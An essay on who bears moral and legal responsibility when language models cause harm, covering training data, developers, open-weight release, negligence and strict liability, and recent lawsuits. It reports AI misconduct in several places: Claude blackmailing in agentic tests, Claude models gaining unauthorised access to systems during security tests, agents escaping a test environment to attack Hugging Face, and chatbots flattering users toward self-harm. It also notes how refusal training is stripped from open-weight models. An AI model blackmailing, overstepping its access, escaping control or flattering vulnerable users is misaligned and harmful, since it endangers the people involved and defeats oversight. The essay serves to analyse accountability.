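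None of this was real misconduct. Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, and they used some models more than others to do this, which makes the failure rates a poor way to rank developers. The results do show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test can still have many other faults.

### What the repair means for blame

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, Claude's blackmail came from its pretraining data and persisted because later training didn't cover enough situations. Anthropic was building Claude to use tools, so even without foreseeing blackmail, it could have seen that chat-based safety training didn't adequately cover tool use. The behaviour's origin in pretraining therefore does little to excuse the company, though it helps show that nobody there intended it.

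It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have found the remedy sooner. The remedy needed only three million tokens, a tiny amount of training text, and Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the examples. But before these experiments, nobody had reason to expect advice about other people's dilemmas to work so well, and the more obvious remedy had little effect. The company has less excuse for not looking for the problem earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models was its first to include a detailed alignment assessment. When Anthropic later ran the blackmail test on the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.6, they failed 86% and 87% of the time.

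Other developers now know about the fault and a possible remedy. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may work differently on other companies' models, so a developer that tries them and fails isn't necessarily to blame. A developer that releases an agent without checking for the fault has a much weaker defence than Anthropic had in 2025.

Anthropic's later decision to leave some boundary training out of Claude Mythos 5 is harder to defend. In 2026, the company trained one version with early tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries and another without them, and released the second. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. In September 2026, after Claude models had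 gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic called leaving the tasks out a mistake.

By then Anthropic had compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more such tasks. It scored both for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away inconvenient evidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The average was about 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the other version. Anthropic didn't have this result when it chose which version to release, and its tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, so it didn't knowingly choose a dangerous model. But it did accept some risk to safety for the sake of usability, and that choice had nothing to do with the contents of the web.

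Even the successful repairs only made Claude less likely to blackmail people, not unable to do it. In one transcript from after the advice training, the model lists blackmail as its first option, works out how the affair could be used against Johnson, and then rejects the idea as manipulative. It would be hard to remove this capability without also removing the ability to understand embarrassment or write a persuasive email. For blackmail, making the model lastingly less likely to do it is probably the right goal. That isn't enough for instructions on making a biological weapon, because further training can undo a model's refusals.

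## Whether training in stages moves responsibility to someone else

Anthropic ran every stage of Claude's training, so no other company could have closed the gap between its pretraining and its safety training. Other models involve more parties. A non-profit may compile the data, a developer may pretrain the model, contractors may rate its answers, a second company may train it further, and a third may sell it. Each can truthfully say that a harmful answer also depended on someone else's work.

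### Who controls what

| Who | What they control | What they can know |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of web text | Their own words | Usually nothing about the model |
| Dataset compilers | Which pages or links go in, and how carefully to check them | The contents, as far as they look |
| Developer of the base model | Choice and filtering of data, testing, release | The model's general abilities and faults, but not every later use |
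| Paid raters | Which of the answers they see to prefer | Those answers and their instructions |
| Companies that fine-tune the model | The examples and rewards they add | Their own data, but rarely the pretraining data |
| Companies that deploy it | The product, its filters and who may use it | Their customers and the complaints they receive |
| Users | The prompt, and what they do with the answer | Their own purpose, but rarely the model's faults |

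The people who wrote the pretraining text are the least to blame. Most of them wrote for human readers, often before the model existed, and had no say in whether a developer copied their work. An exception is someone who plants malicious pages in the hope that a model will learn from them.

Raters have more influence but little independence, because the developer writes their instructions, picks the answers they compare and decides how to use their choices. Some raters may also be victims of the process. *LAAF* (2026), a survey that sorts language model harms by the stage at which they begin, lists exploitative annotation labour among those that arise before release.

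One company often develops a model and another deploys it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' limitations but not how other people will use the models. Deployers control how the models are adapted to the settings where harm happens, but they are often smaller companies with less technical skill.

Users can provoke a harmful answer, but *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) points out that no prompt can correct for biased or incomplete training data. Providers' terms of service nevertheless tend to make users responsible for the output. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that systematically defames a public figure. Under such terms, the users who received the false statements would be liable.

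### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. To assign responsibility, Thompson asked whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the usual solutions, which place responsibility on whoever is at the top or on the group as a whole.

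Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, observing that the most obvious cause of a mishap is often far removed from the decisions behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, extends her account to machine learning. When a chatbot insults someone, the obvious cause is the model or the user's prompt, but the decision that mattered may have been a choice of dataset two years earlier. Developers also build on pretrained models that are the work of many people.

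Someone may still be to blame. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can meet. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think it hasty to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. If poor records make it hard to find out who chose the data, the company that should have kept better ones can hardly use that as a defence.

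*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) contrasts AI models with most institutions, where several people handle an important decision and one can catch another's mistake. A model combines the influence of its data, raters and written principles in a single set of parameters, and a flaw in any of these reaches every copy unless a later check catches it. Singhal would trace responsibility to everyone involved, according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that standard, the developer bears a great deal of responsibility, while someone whose forum post ended up in the training data bears almost none.

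### One company or several

When one company runs every stage, the problem is mostly internal. The data team may leave abuse in the corpus because it expects the safety team to train the model not to repeat it, while the safety team may assume the data team has already removed the worst. These assumptions may excuse the employees who made them, but not the company, which divided the work and could have checked whether the two teams together had dealt with the abuse.

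Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, suggests that an organisation can prevent such gaps by naming particular people to oversee its structure and recommend changes, and giving them enough independence and knowledge to do so. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when a later disaster results from many people's actions. Thompson admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem that arises because many are involved.

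A company might also argue that if it hadn't trained on the web, a competitor would have. Thompson replies that if this kind of excuse works for one person, it works for everyone else too, so nobody would be responsible for what they all did.

Responsibility is divided when different firms carry out the stages. Suppose a firm trains another developer's open-weight model on recordings of appointment calls and sells it to a clinic as a chatbot. The calls are harmless, but training on them makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the chatbot gives a suicidal patient dangerous advice. The original developer never saw the calls. The second firm could have repeated the safety tests before selling the chatbot, and the clinic knew that some of its patients would be vulnerable.

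The developer may still share the blame. Published research had shown that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. The developer gave the next firm what it needed to take over responsibility if it warned of this and supplied suitable tests, but not if it merely advertised the model as safe. The warning would serve the same purpose as the operating manual in Matthias's argument. Cooper and colleagues similarly suggest that the creator of a pretrained model may be partly to blame for later harm if it did not specify the intended use clearly enough.

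One firm's blame doesn't reduce the other's. If the developer gave no warning and the second firm ran no tests, both were careless, even if a contract between them makes only one of them pay.

### Safety training as a defence and as an admission

A developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests seems less blameworthy than one that did nothing to prevent harm. The best reply is that this effort doesn't make up for carelessness elsewhere. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues draw on a traditional view that recklessness or negligence is enough for blame, while credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. They apply this view mainly to people who use language models. Applied to developers, it implies that hard work on refusals may earn some credit but can't excuse a failure to look at the training data.

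Effort matters when it amounts to the care the developer owed. How much it counts depends on whether the developer had good reason to expect the training to work. In 2023, before the research on shallow safety alignment, a company could more easily believe that a model was safe if it refused nearly every test request.

The same training can also count against the developer, but refusals about nerve agents don't by themselves prove that the developer knew its model could help make them. The argument that they do wrongly assumes that nobody trains a model to refuse what it cannot do. Rathi and Radford taught models to refuse medical questions after filtering medicine out of their training data, and a cautious company may write refusals for every subject on a list without first checking what its model knows.

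A weaker but more convincing claim is that refusal training shows the developer had that kind of harm in mind. Thompson considers such general foresight enough for responsibility. An oil executive can be responsible without foreseeing that a particular crew will skip a procedure, as long as the executive should have known that such mistakes were likely.

The developer's best reply is that treating precautions as admissions punishes careful companies. Treating them this way would also strengthen the incentive not to look for faults, which Rane already considers a problem. But a developer gains nothing by skipping safety training if critics judge developers by the faults they should have found.

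Ordinary people seem to blame a developer who skips testing about as much as one who knows an AI is dangerous and releases it anyway. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave each of 159 people one of two stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In one, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer similar ratings in both stories for blame and for causing the harm. The user's behavior also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. The user ordered the hacking in the first story but only asked the AI to make money in the second.

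The third argument is that a developer who knows its safety training works only partly seems to have a duty to add other safeguards or hold back the model. Thompson similarly argues that even if regulators had to allow deep-water drilling, they could have required the oil companies to spend more on safety in proportion to the greater risk.

Every safeguard is partial, so a duty to wait for a perfect one would forbid every useful model. Developers can still be expected to take the next reasonable precaution. For insults, this may be a filter on the model's answers and a way for people to complain. Users can switch off such a filter on an open-weight model, so if the model has weapons knowledge, the developer may have to remove that knowledge or keep the parameters private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tying the release of open-weight models to concrete, testable safety criteria and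 deferring release where it would not be safe. If the criteria were fixed in advance, developers would also know when they had done enough.

### The same answer from four models

Suppose that in 2026 four large language models of the same size give a user the same correct instructions for making a virus more contagious. Model A had only routine data cleaning and no safety training. Model B had safety training. Model C had safety training, and its developer also filtered text about biological weapons out of the pretraining data. These three run only on their developers' computers. Model D began as a copy of B, but its developer published the parameters, and a stranger then trained it to stop refusing.

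| Model | Developer's control | Developer's knowledge | Reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neither safeguard | Over the data, the training and the release | Should have expected such answers | Safety training, at the least |
| B: safety training only | The same | Knew that refusals can fail | Filtering the data and screening answers |
| C: both | The same, with less dangerous knowledge left in the model | Knew that filters miss things | Screening answers, or withholding the model |
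| D: safety training removed | Over the original model and its publication, but not over the later training | Should have expected someone to remove the refusals | Filtering the data, or keeping the parameters private |

Developer A is to blame. It could have taught its model to refuse without reading all the training data, so the fact that nobody could read it all is no excuse.

The verdict on B depends on whether filtering would have worked. If it would have removed the knowledge for less than 1% of the training budget, as in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, B's developer neglected an easy precaution. But those models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a filter apparently failed in gpt-oss. If filtering would have failed here too, or would have made the model useless for vaccine research, B's developer has a good defence, provided it also screened requests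 and answers.

With C, it matters how the model came to give the answer. If the user pasted in a scientific paper, which filtered models can still use, the developer contributed little. If the filter missed important documents, the developer's blame depends on whether it tested what the finished model knew. The model may also have worked out the instructions from harmless papers, but researchers don't yet know how often that happens in practice.

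The stranger who altered D deserves the most blame for that answer, assuming they removed its refusals so that it would give such answers. The original developer could still have expected someone to do this. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

It is harder to say whether filtering would have helped D. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring filtered knowledge of this kind would cost less than $100 in computing. If attackers can easily get suitable data, filtering would barely have delayed a competent attacker, and the only effective precaution was not to publish. If suitable data is hard to find, as O'Brien and colleagues expect, filtering might have stopped many people, and D's developer is more to blame for not filtering.

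The verdicts change if the answer is a racist insult. Filtering out toxic text hasn't given lasting protection, so B's developer is hardly more to blame than C's. For D, the lack of a filter matters much less, and the main question is whether the developer should have published the model at all.

### Giving up later correction

Unlike B's developer, D's developer can't withdraw or repair the model after the first complaint. Publishing the parameters is the last decision D's developer fully controls, so it must first look for faults that B's developer could fix later.

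*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* discusses releasing a model in stages, which is one way to find such faults. The developer first gives people partial access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. A developer that skips this step loses its best chance to learn from real users before the release becomes irreversible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The developer of a closed model may then face attacks that another company's release made easier.

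*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) defends open release by pointing out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from closed models too. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as well as to the open-weight Llama 2. But even if the models are equally easy to corrupt, the closed model's developer has more ways to respond.

A better defence is that publishing a model lets other people study and improve it, and that those who modify it make their own choices. A business that downloads a model and switches off its safety filter is responsible for doing so. But that doesn't excuse a developer that could have expected serious harm and had a reasonable way to prevent it.

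### How people assign credit and blame

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested the proposed asymmetry on 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin wrote the post by hand in some versions, and a language model produced it in others. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation.

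In the three countries with usable data on the handwritten version, Robin's credit for the useful post was 12 to 25 points lower (out of 100) when Robin used a standard language model than when Robin wrote it by hand. Blame for the harmful post stayed about the same in the United States and China and rose by 11 points in Britain. When the model had been fine-tuned on Robin's own writing, British, American and Singaporean participants gave Robin more credit than for using a standard model, but no more blame. These results concern someone who published a text after barely reading it. The experiment didn't cover the company that built the model.

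When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the bank-hacking story, participants blamed the user less, especially when the user had only asked for money, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed. Participants rated each party separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another.

Blaming the AI creates a practical problem, because a model can't compensate anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. Each participant judged two cases. Among those whose answers passed the checks, 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

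Three participants initially divided fault the same way in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company deploying the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One later moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

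In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, ruling it out moved at least some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. Part of this was proportional scaling, but in 27% the victim or the user received more than scaling would explain. Singhal worries that the model absorbs blame that belongs to the people behind it, but these results suggest that ruling out the model doesn't reliably return the blame to the company. Where a court deducts the victim's share of fault from the damages, the third participant's change would cost the victim another 15% of the value of their loss.

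## How courts and lawmakers assign liability

A court can order a developer to pay for harm without deciding whether the developer deserves moral criticism. Liability depends on whether a legal rule covers the harm, and the rules differ in how much the origin of a harmful output matters. Under some rules, the training data is one of several things a careful developer would have checked, while under others it is almost irrelevant. In one part of American law, a developer might benefit from proving that the words came from the web.

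### What a negligence claim requires

Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today. The person suing has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it by taking too little care, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

People generally owe a duty of care when their activities create a foreseeable risk of injuring others. This applies whether the risk comes from web text or from badly chosen rewards. But judges narrow the duty for ordinary business. American courts have ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether customers have valid driving licences. A developer could ask for similar treatment when a customer misuses a useful model.

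A developer can breach its duty by choosing data carelessly, doing inadequate safety training, or releasing a model too hastily. The claimant can rely on whichever lapse is easiest to prove. That is rarely the choice of data, because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, whereas anyone can read the harmful conversation.

Causation is a bigger obstacle to claims about data. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. In the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering cut unsafe outputs by only about a fifth. If a commercial model behaved the same way, filtering would have had about a 20% chance of preventing any one unsafe picture, which is too low to meet that standard. A developer could have been careless with its data and still win. Causation would be easier to show for dangerous biology,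 because the filtered models in "Deep Ignorance" scored at about chance level on the harder test.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap, but a developer can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

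The last requirement, damage, excludes many harmful outputs, because negligence law seldom covers purely emotional or financial harm. If a chatbot subjects someone to a stream of racist abuse, that person will usually have no claim in negligence, however badly the developer chose the training data.

### Pricing a data filter

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He suggested that a person is careless to omit a precaution if

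$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. Few precautions reduce a risk to zero, so the useful comparison is between the burden and the amount by which the precaution reduces the expected loss.

Suppose a developer could filter weapons biology out of its training data. Computing and testing would cost $2 million, and the company would lose $3 million in sales because the model would be worse at biology, for a total burden of $5 million. Without the filter, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will help someone cause an outbreak costing $20 billion, an expected loss of $20 million. The filter would cut that chance by 40%, reducing the expected loss by $8 million. Because that reduction is larger than the $5 million burden, it would be careless not to use the filter.

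The table adds other invented cases. In the last two, the model makes 300 damaging false accusations a year, each costing its victim $50,000.

| Precaution | Burden | Reduction in expected loss | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter, model kept on the developer's computers | $5 million | 40% of $20 million = $8 million | Yes |
| Same filter, open-weight model whose users can easily restore the knowledge | $5 million | 10% of $20 million = $2 million | No |
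| Deleting known libels from the training data | $2 million | 10 accusations = $0.5 million | No |
| Training the model to admit when it knows little about a person | $1 million | 200 accusations = $10 million | Yes |

The formula compares the burden and benefit of precautions, regardless of who wrote the harmful text. A developer may therefore have to correct in later training a fault that began in pretraining, or the reverse. The developer of the open-weight model could also be liable, because keeping the parameters private is another precaution with its own burden and benefit.

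The results depend on the estimates. If the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 10,000, the first filter is worth only $0.8 million and omitting it is reasonable. Nobody can measure such a probability well, and judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, without asking them to do the calculation. Still, the formula shows which evidence would help, chiefly the cost of filtering and its measured effect on the finished model.

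### When nobody else takes the precaution

A developer might be liable for failing to filter out weapons knowledge even if its competitors don't filter it either. Hand rejected a defense based on industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather forecast and take shelter, but most tug owners didn't supply them. Hand held the owners of the two tugs liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device.

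Custom remains useful evidence. If no competent developer takes a precaution, it may be impractical or its value may be unknown, as was arguably true of weapons filters before the experiments of 2025. Following custom becomes a weaker defence once published work shows that a precaution is cheap and effective. Developers who all copy one another's routine data cleaning could be held liable despite following custom, as the tug owners were.

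Ramakrishnan notes that some scholars would rather hold AI developers to a professional standard, the kind applied to doctors. Malpractice law has traditionally given much more weight to what other members of the profession do. For training data, this could favor developers, since the profession mostly removes duplicates and pornography and has few other settled practices.

### Defective products

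Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. American law recognises three kinds of defect, and data plays a different role in each.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle in a good batch, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. Ramakrishnan thinks this category probably doesn't suit the serious flaws of AI models. Users of the same model all get the same parameters, so there is usually no sound copy to compare with the faulty one, even if the flaw comes from a few poisonous documents in an otherwise clean dataset.

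A design defect affects every copy of a product. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A claimant could point to a model trained on filtered data, but would have to show that filtering would have worked at an acceptable cost, which is close to the calculation for negligence. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. Under that test, a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide is defective whether it learned to do so from a forum or from raters who liked agreeable answers.

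The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning. The training data matters here mainly as evidence of what the company knew. A developer that had found thousands of pages in its corpus promoting self-harm would struggle to justify not warning parents.

A chatbot may not legally count as a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and services fall under ordinary negligence. He adds that product liability wouldn't cover harm from models that a company uses only internally, from stolen parameters, or from many open-weight releases, because nobody has sold anything.

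### Weil's case for strict liability

American courts apply strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to extend it to advanced AI.

Weil argues for strict liability because so little is known about how to make AI safe. To prove negligence, a victim has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and for the worst failures, no one may yet know of one. A developer that followed customary practice would then pay nothing, even though it chose to impose the risk and hoped to profit from it. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court could have identified. Weil would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, because no company could pay for an actual catastrophe.

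Under this rule, the origin of the output would hardly matter. A victim would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not why the model behaved as it did. The developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody could have found the bad documents.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that under strict liability, developers pay for all the harm their models do but don't get credit for all the good. Suppose the weapons filter would also set back medical research, at a cost of $10 million to people outside the company. The total burden would then be $15 million, more than the $8 million the filter saves. A court applying negligence could count the lost research and excuse the developer for leaving the filter out. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $20 million without the filter and $12 million with it. Spending $5 million on the filter saves the developer $8 million,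 so it installs the filter, and the public is worse off.

Weil replies that governments should subsidise AI development that benefits others. Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would help, because even a heavily subsidised developer would gain by removing any ability that might lead to a legal claim. Subsidising each useful ability would require the government to know which answers were worth paying for.

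He also gives examples in which strict liability seems plainly unfair. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner can rob a digital wallet. In another, a university carelessly fine-tunes a well-built model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. It is hard to see why the original developer should pay in either case if it had no reason to expect the harm.

These examples count against strict liability for everything a model does, but less strongly against strict liability limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundary would be hard to draw, since finding flaws in software overlaps with attacking it, and that courts have mostly refused to apply this kind of liability to sellers of dangerous products, such as guns. Legislators could change that rule. The boundary is also easier to draw for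 pathogen design than for finding software flaws, because pathogen design is easier to separate from a model's ordinary uses, so the narrower liability seems most defensible for biology.

### A rule for malfunctions

Weil is right that carelessness can be hard to prove. Ramakrishnan proposes to address this within negligence law by letting a jury infer that the developer was careless if its model has clearly malfunctioned, even without expert testimony or any other evidence of what the developer did wrong. A stronger version of the proposal would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

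He suggests that a malfunction could be defined as a model doing something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, breaking a clear public expectation of safety, or acting against the developer's specific intentions. One of his examples is a chatbot that confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, after which the user kills her.

This would make disputes about training data much less expensive. The victim's family wouldn't have to obtain the corpus and pay specialists to work out whether the chatbot had learned to agree with delusions from web text, the example conversations or the reward model. The developer knows far more about that and would have a strong reason to investigate it.

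The rule would be less helpful to people harmed by a model that worked as intended. A developer may want biologists to get correct answers about a virus, and a plausible but wrong diagnosis isn't clearly a malfunction either. In such cases the claimant would still need evidence about filtering, safety training or access.

### Paying for what you find

Ramakrishnan worries that any form of tort liability discourages developers from looking for risks and publishing what they find. Once a company records that its model flatters unstable people, a claimant can use the document to show that the company knew about the risk. Society depends heavily on these companies to discover what their models might do, so he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

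In a recent suit over a shooting, the claimant relies on an alleged internal warning about a model's flattery. In another recent complaint, California cites OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the company foresaw one. Using such material is fair to the victims, but it may lead lawyers at other companies to discourage similar warnings.

Negligence law holds people responsible for dangers they should have known about, as well as those they knew about. This works less well for dangers that aren't obvious, because a claimant may never learn that a test would have revealed them. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks before any harm occurs.

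### When the web might be a legal shield

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. If a chatbot's answer counted as information provided by the people who wrote its training data, its developer might have the same protection. The origin of the output could then defeat the whole case, while in other contexts it is at most a partial excuse.

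Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that this is a poor description of most chatbots, because a language model generally composes new text instead of copying a particular work. ChatGPT once wrote that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The claim was false, and they write that this "isn't a problem of bad inputs." Lemley had written articles about trade secrets, and the model may have connected his name with the offence.

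The protection more plausibly covers a system that only quotes web pages and names the source. This creates an odd incentive, because a developer could gain immunity if its system repeats other people's libels word for word, but lose it if the system writes a more careful summary. Henderson and colleagues urge courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage investment in particular mechanisms that make models safer.

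Even when a developer has no immunity, people falsely accused by a chatbot have difficulty winning defamation suits. Defamation law usually requires some fault by the speaker, which is hard to show when nobody at the company knew about the statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. The court considered OpenAI's work to reduce such errors and its warnings to users. Later training and warnings therefore helped OpenAI's defense, while an argument that the error came from web data would have been irrelevant.

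### Garcia and Raine

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known case in which a claimant directly challenged the training data. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the company that made it, the company's founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the app. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* lists wrongful death, negligence and deceptive trade practices among her claims.

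In her amended complaint, Garcia made the training data one part of a broader argument about design. She alleged that the model had been trained on datasets known for toxic conversations and sexually explicit material, and cited the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". She also objected to the way the app presented itself as a person, its lack of protection for children and the decision to release it.

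The defendants replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Judge Anne Conway rejected this argument at an early stage of the case, on 21 May 2025, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that point. She allowed the product liability claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The order that Garcia (2025) lists in her Senate testimony granted the defendants' motion in part, dismissing a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

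The judge's distinction could still allow claims about training data, because choosing a corpus full of sexual conversations is a decision about how to build the app, even though its effects appear as words. No jury will test the allegation in this case. According to Ramakrishnan, Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related suits.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025, is mainly about decisions OpenAI made after pretraining. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be agreeable and to encourage emotional dependence, weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm, and shortened safety testing to release the model sooner. OpenAI answered that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had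 directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI would struggle to defend such a case by blaming text from the web, because the Raines' complaint is about a manner of speaking that the company allegedly chose and rewarded, and about its choice of release date. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, sued OpenAI and the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner discussed his plans with ChatGPT over several months, and that ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs and explained how to load and fire them. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, he also asked when the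 student union was busiest.

Joshi criticises the product's design, its lack of safeguards and the decision to release GPT-4o despite internal warnings about flattery. She says ChatGPT should have detected the danger from the conversations as a whole and alerted a person. These criticisms concern later training, monitoring and release, and she doesn't argue that OpenAI should have kept facts about guns out of the training data.

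In arguing against Section 230 protection, she does bring up the data, saying that OpenAI itself is responsible for creating and developing the information it uses to train ChatGPT. That goes too far if she means that OpenAI wrote the web text it trains on. But the law doesn't protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, and she has a better argument that OpenAI helped create the answers Ikner received.

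OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage harm. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that people ask such questions for many innocent reasons, and urges readers to consider where else Ikner could have found the answers. This is a serious argument about causation if the complaint is that ChatGPT supplied facts, because a shotgun manual could have supplied them too. It is weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have noticed months of warning signs, because a manual's publisher would have had no such signs to notice.

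In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In that summary, the defence is based on duty and foreseeability, not on where ChatGPT's answers came from. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company either, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. A survivor, Reese Gourley, had filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

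### The states against OpenAI

State governments have wider powers than grieving families because they can sue to protect the public. Florida was the first state to sue, filing against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside safeguards, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

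Eight more states were suing under consumer protection laws by mid-October, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026): Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT coached people to hurt themselves or others and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. These claims concern the chatbot's trained behaviour, its release and, above all, the company's promises. Under such laws, pretraining data would matter mostly if a company had misdescribed it, for instance by advertising a filter it never ran.

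OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. AsiaOne points out that all the allegations may concern events before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The timing could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change, but it wouldn't excuse any earlier deception.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). Its case is different because it concerns models OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards during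 experiments, using a flawed test environment and missing signs that agents had already escaped. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

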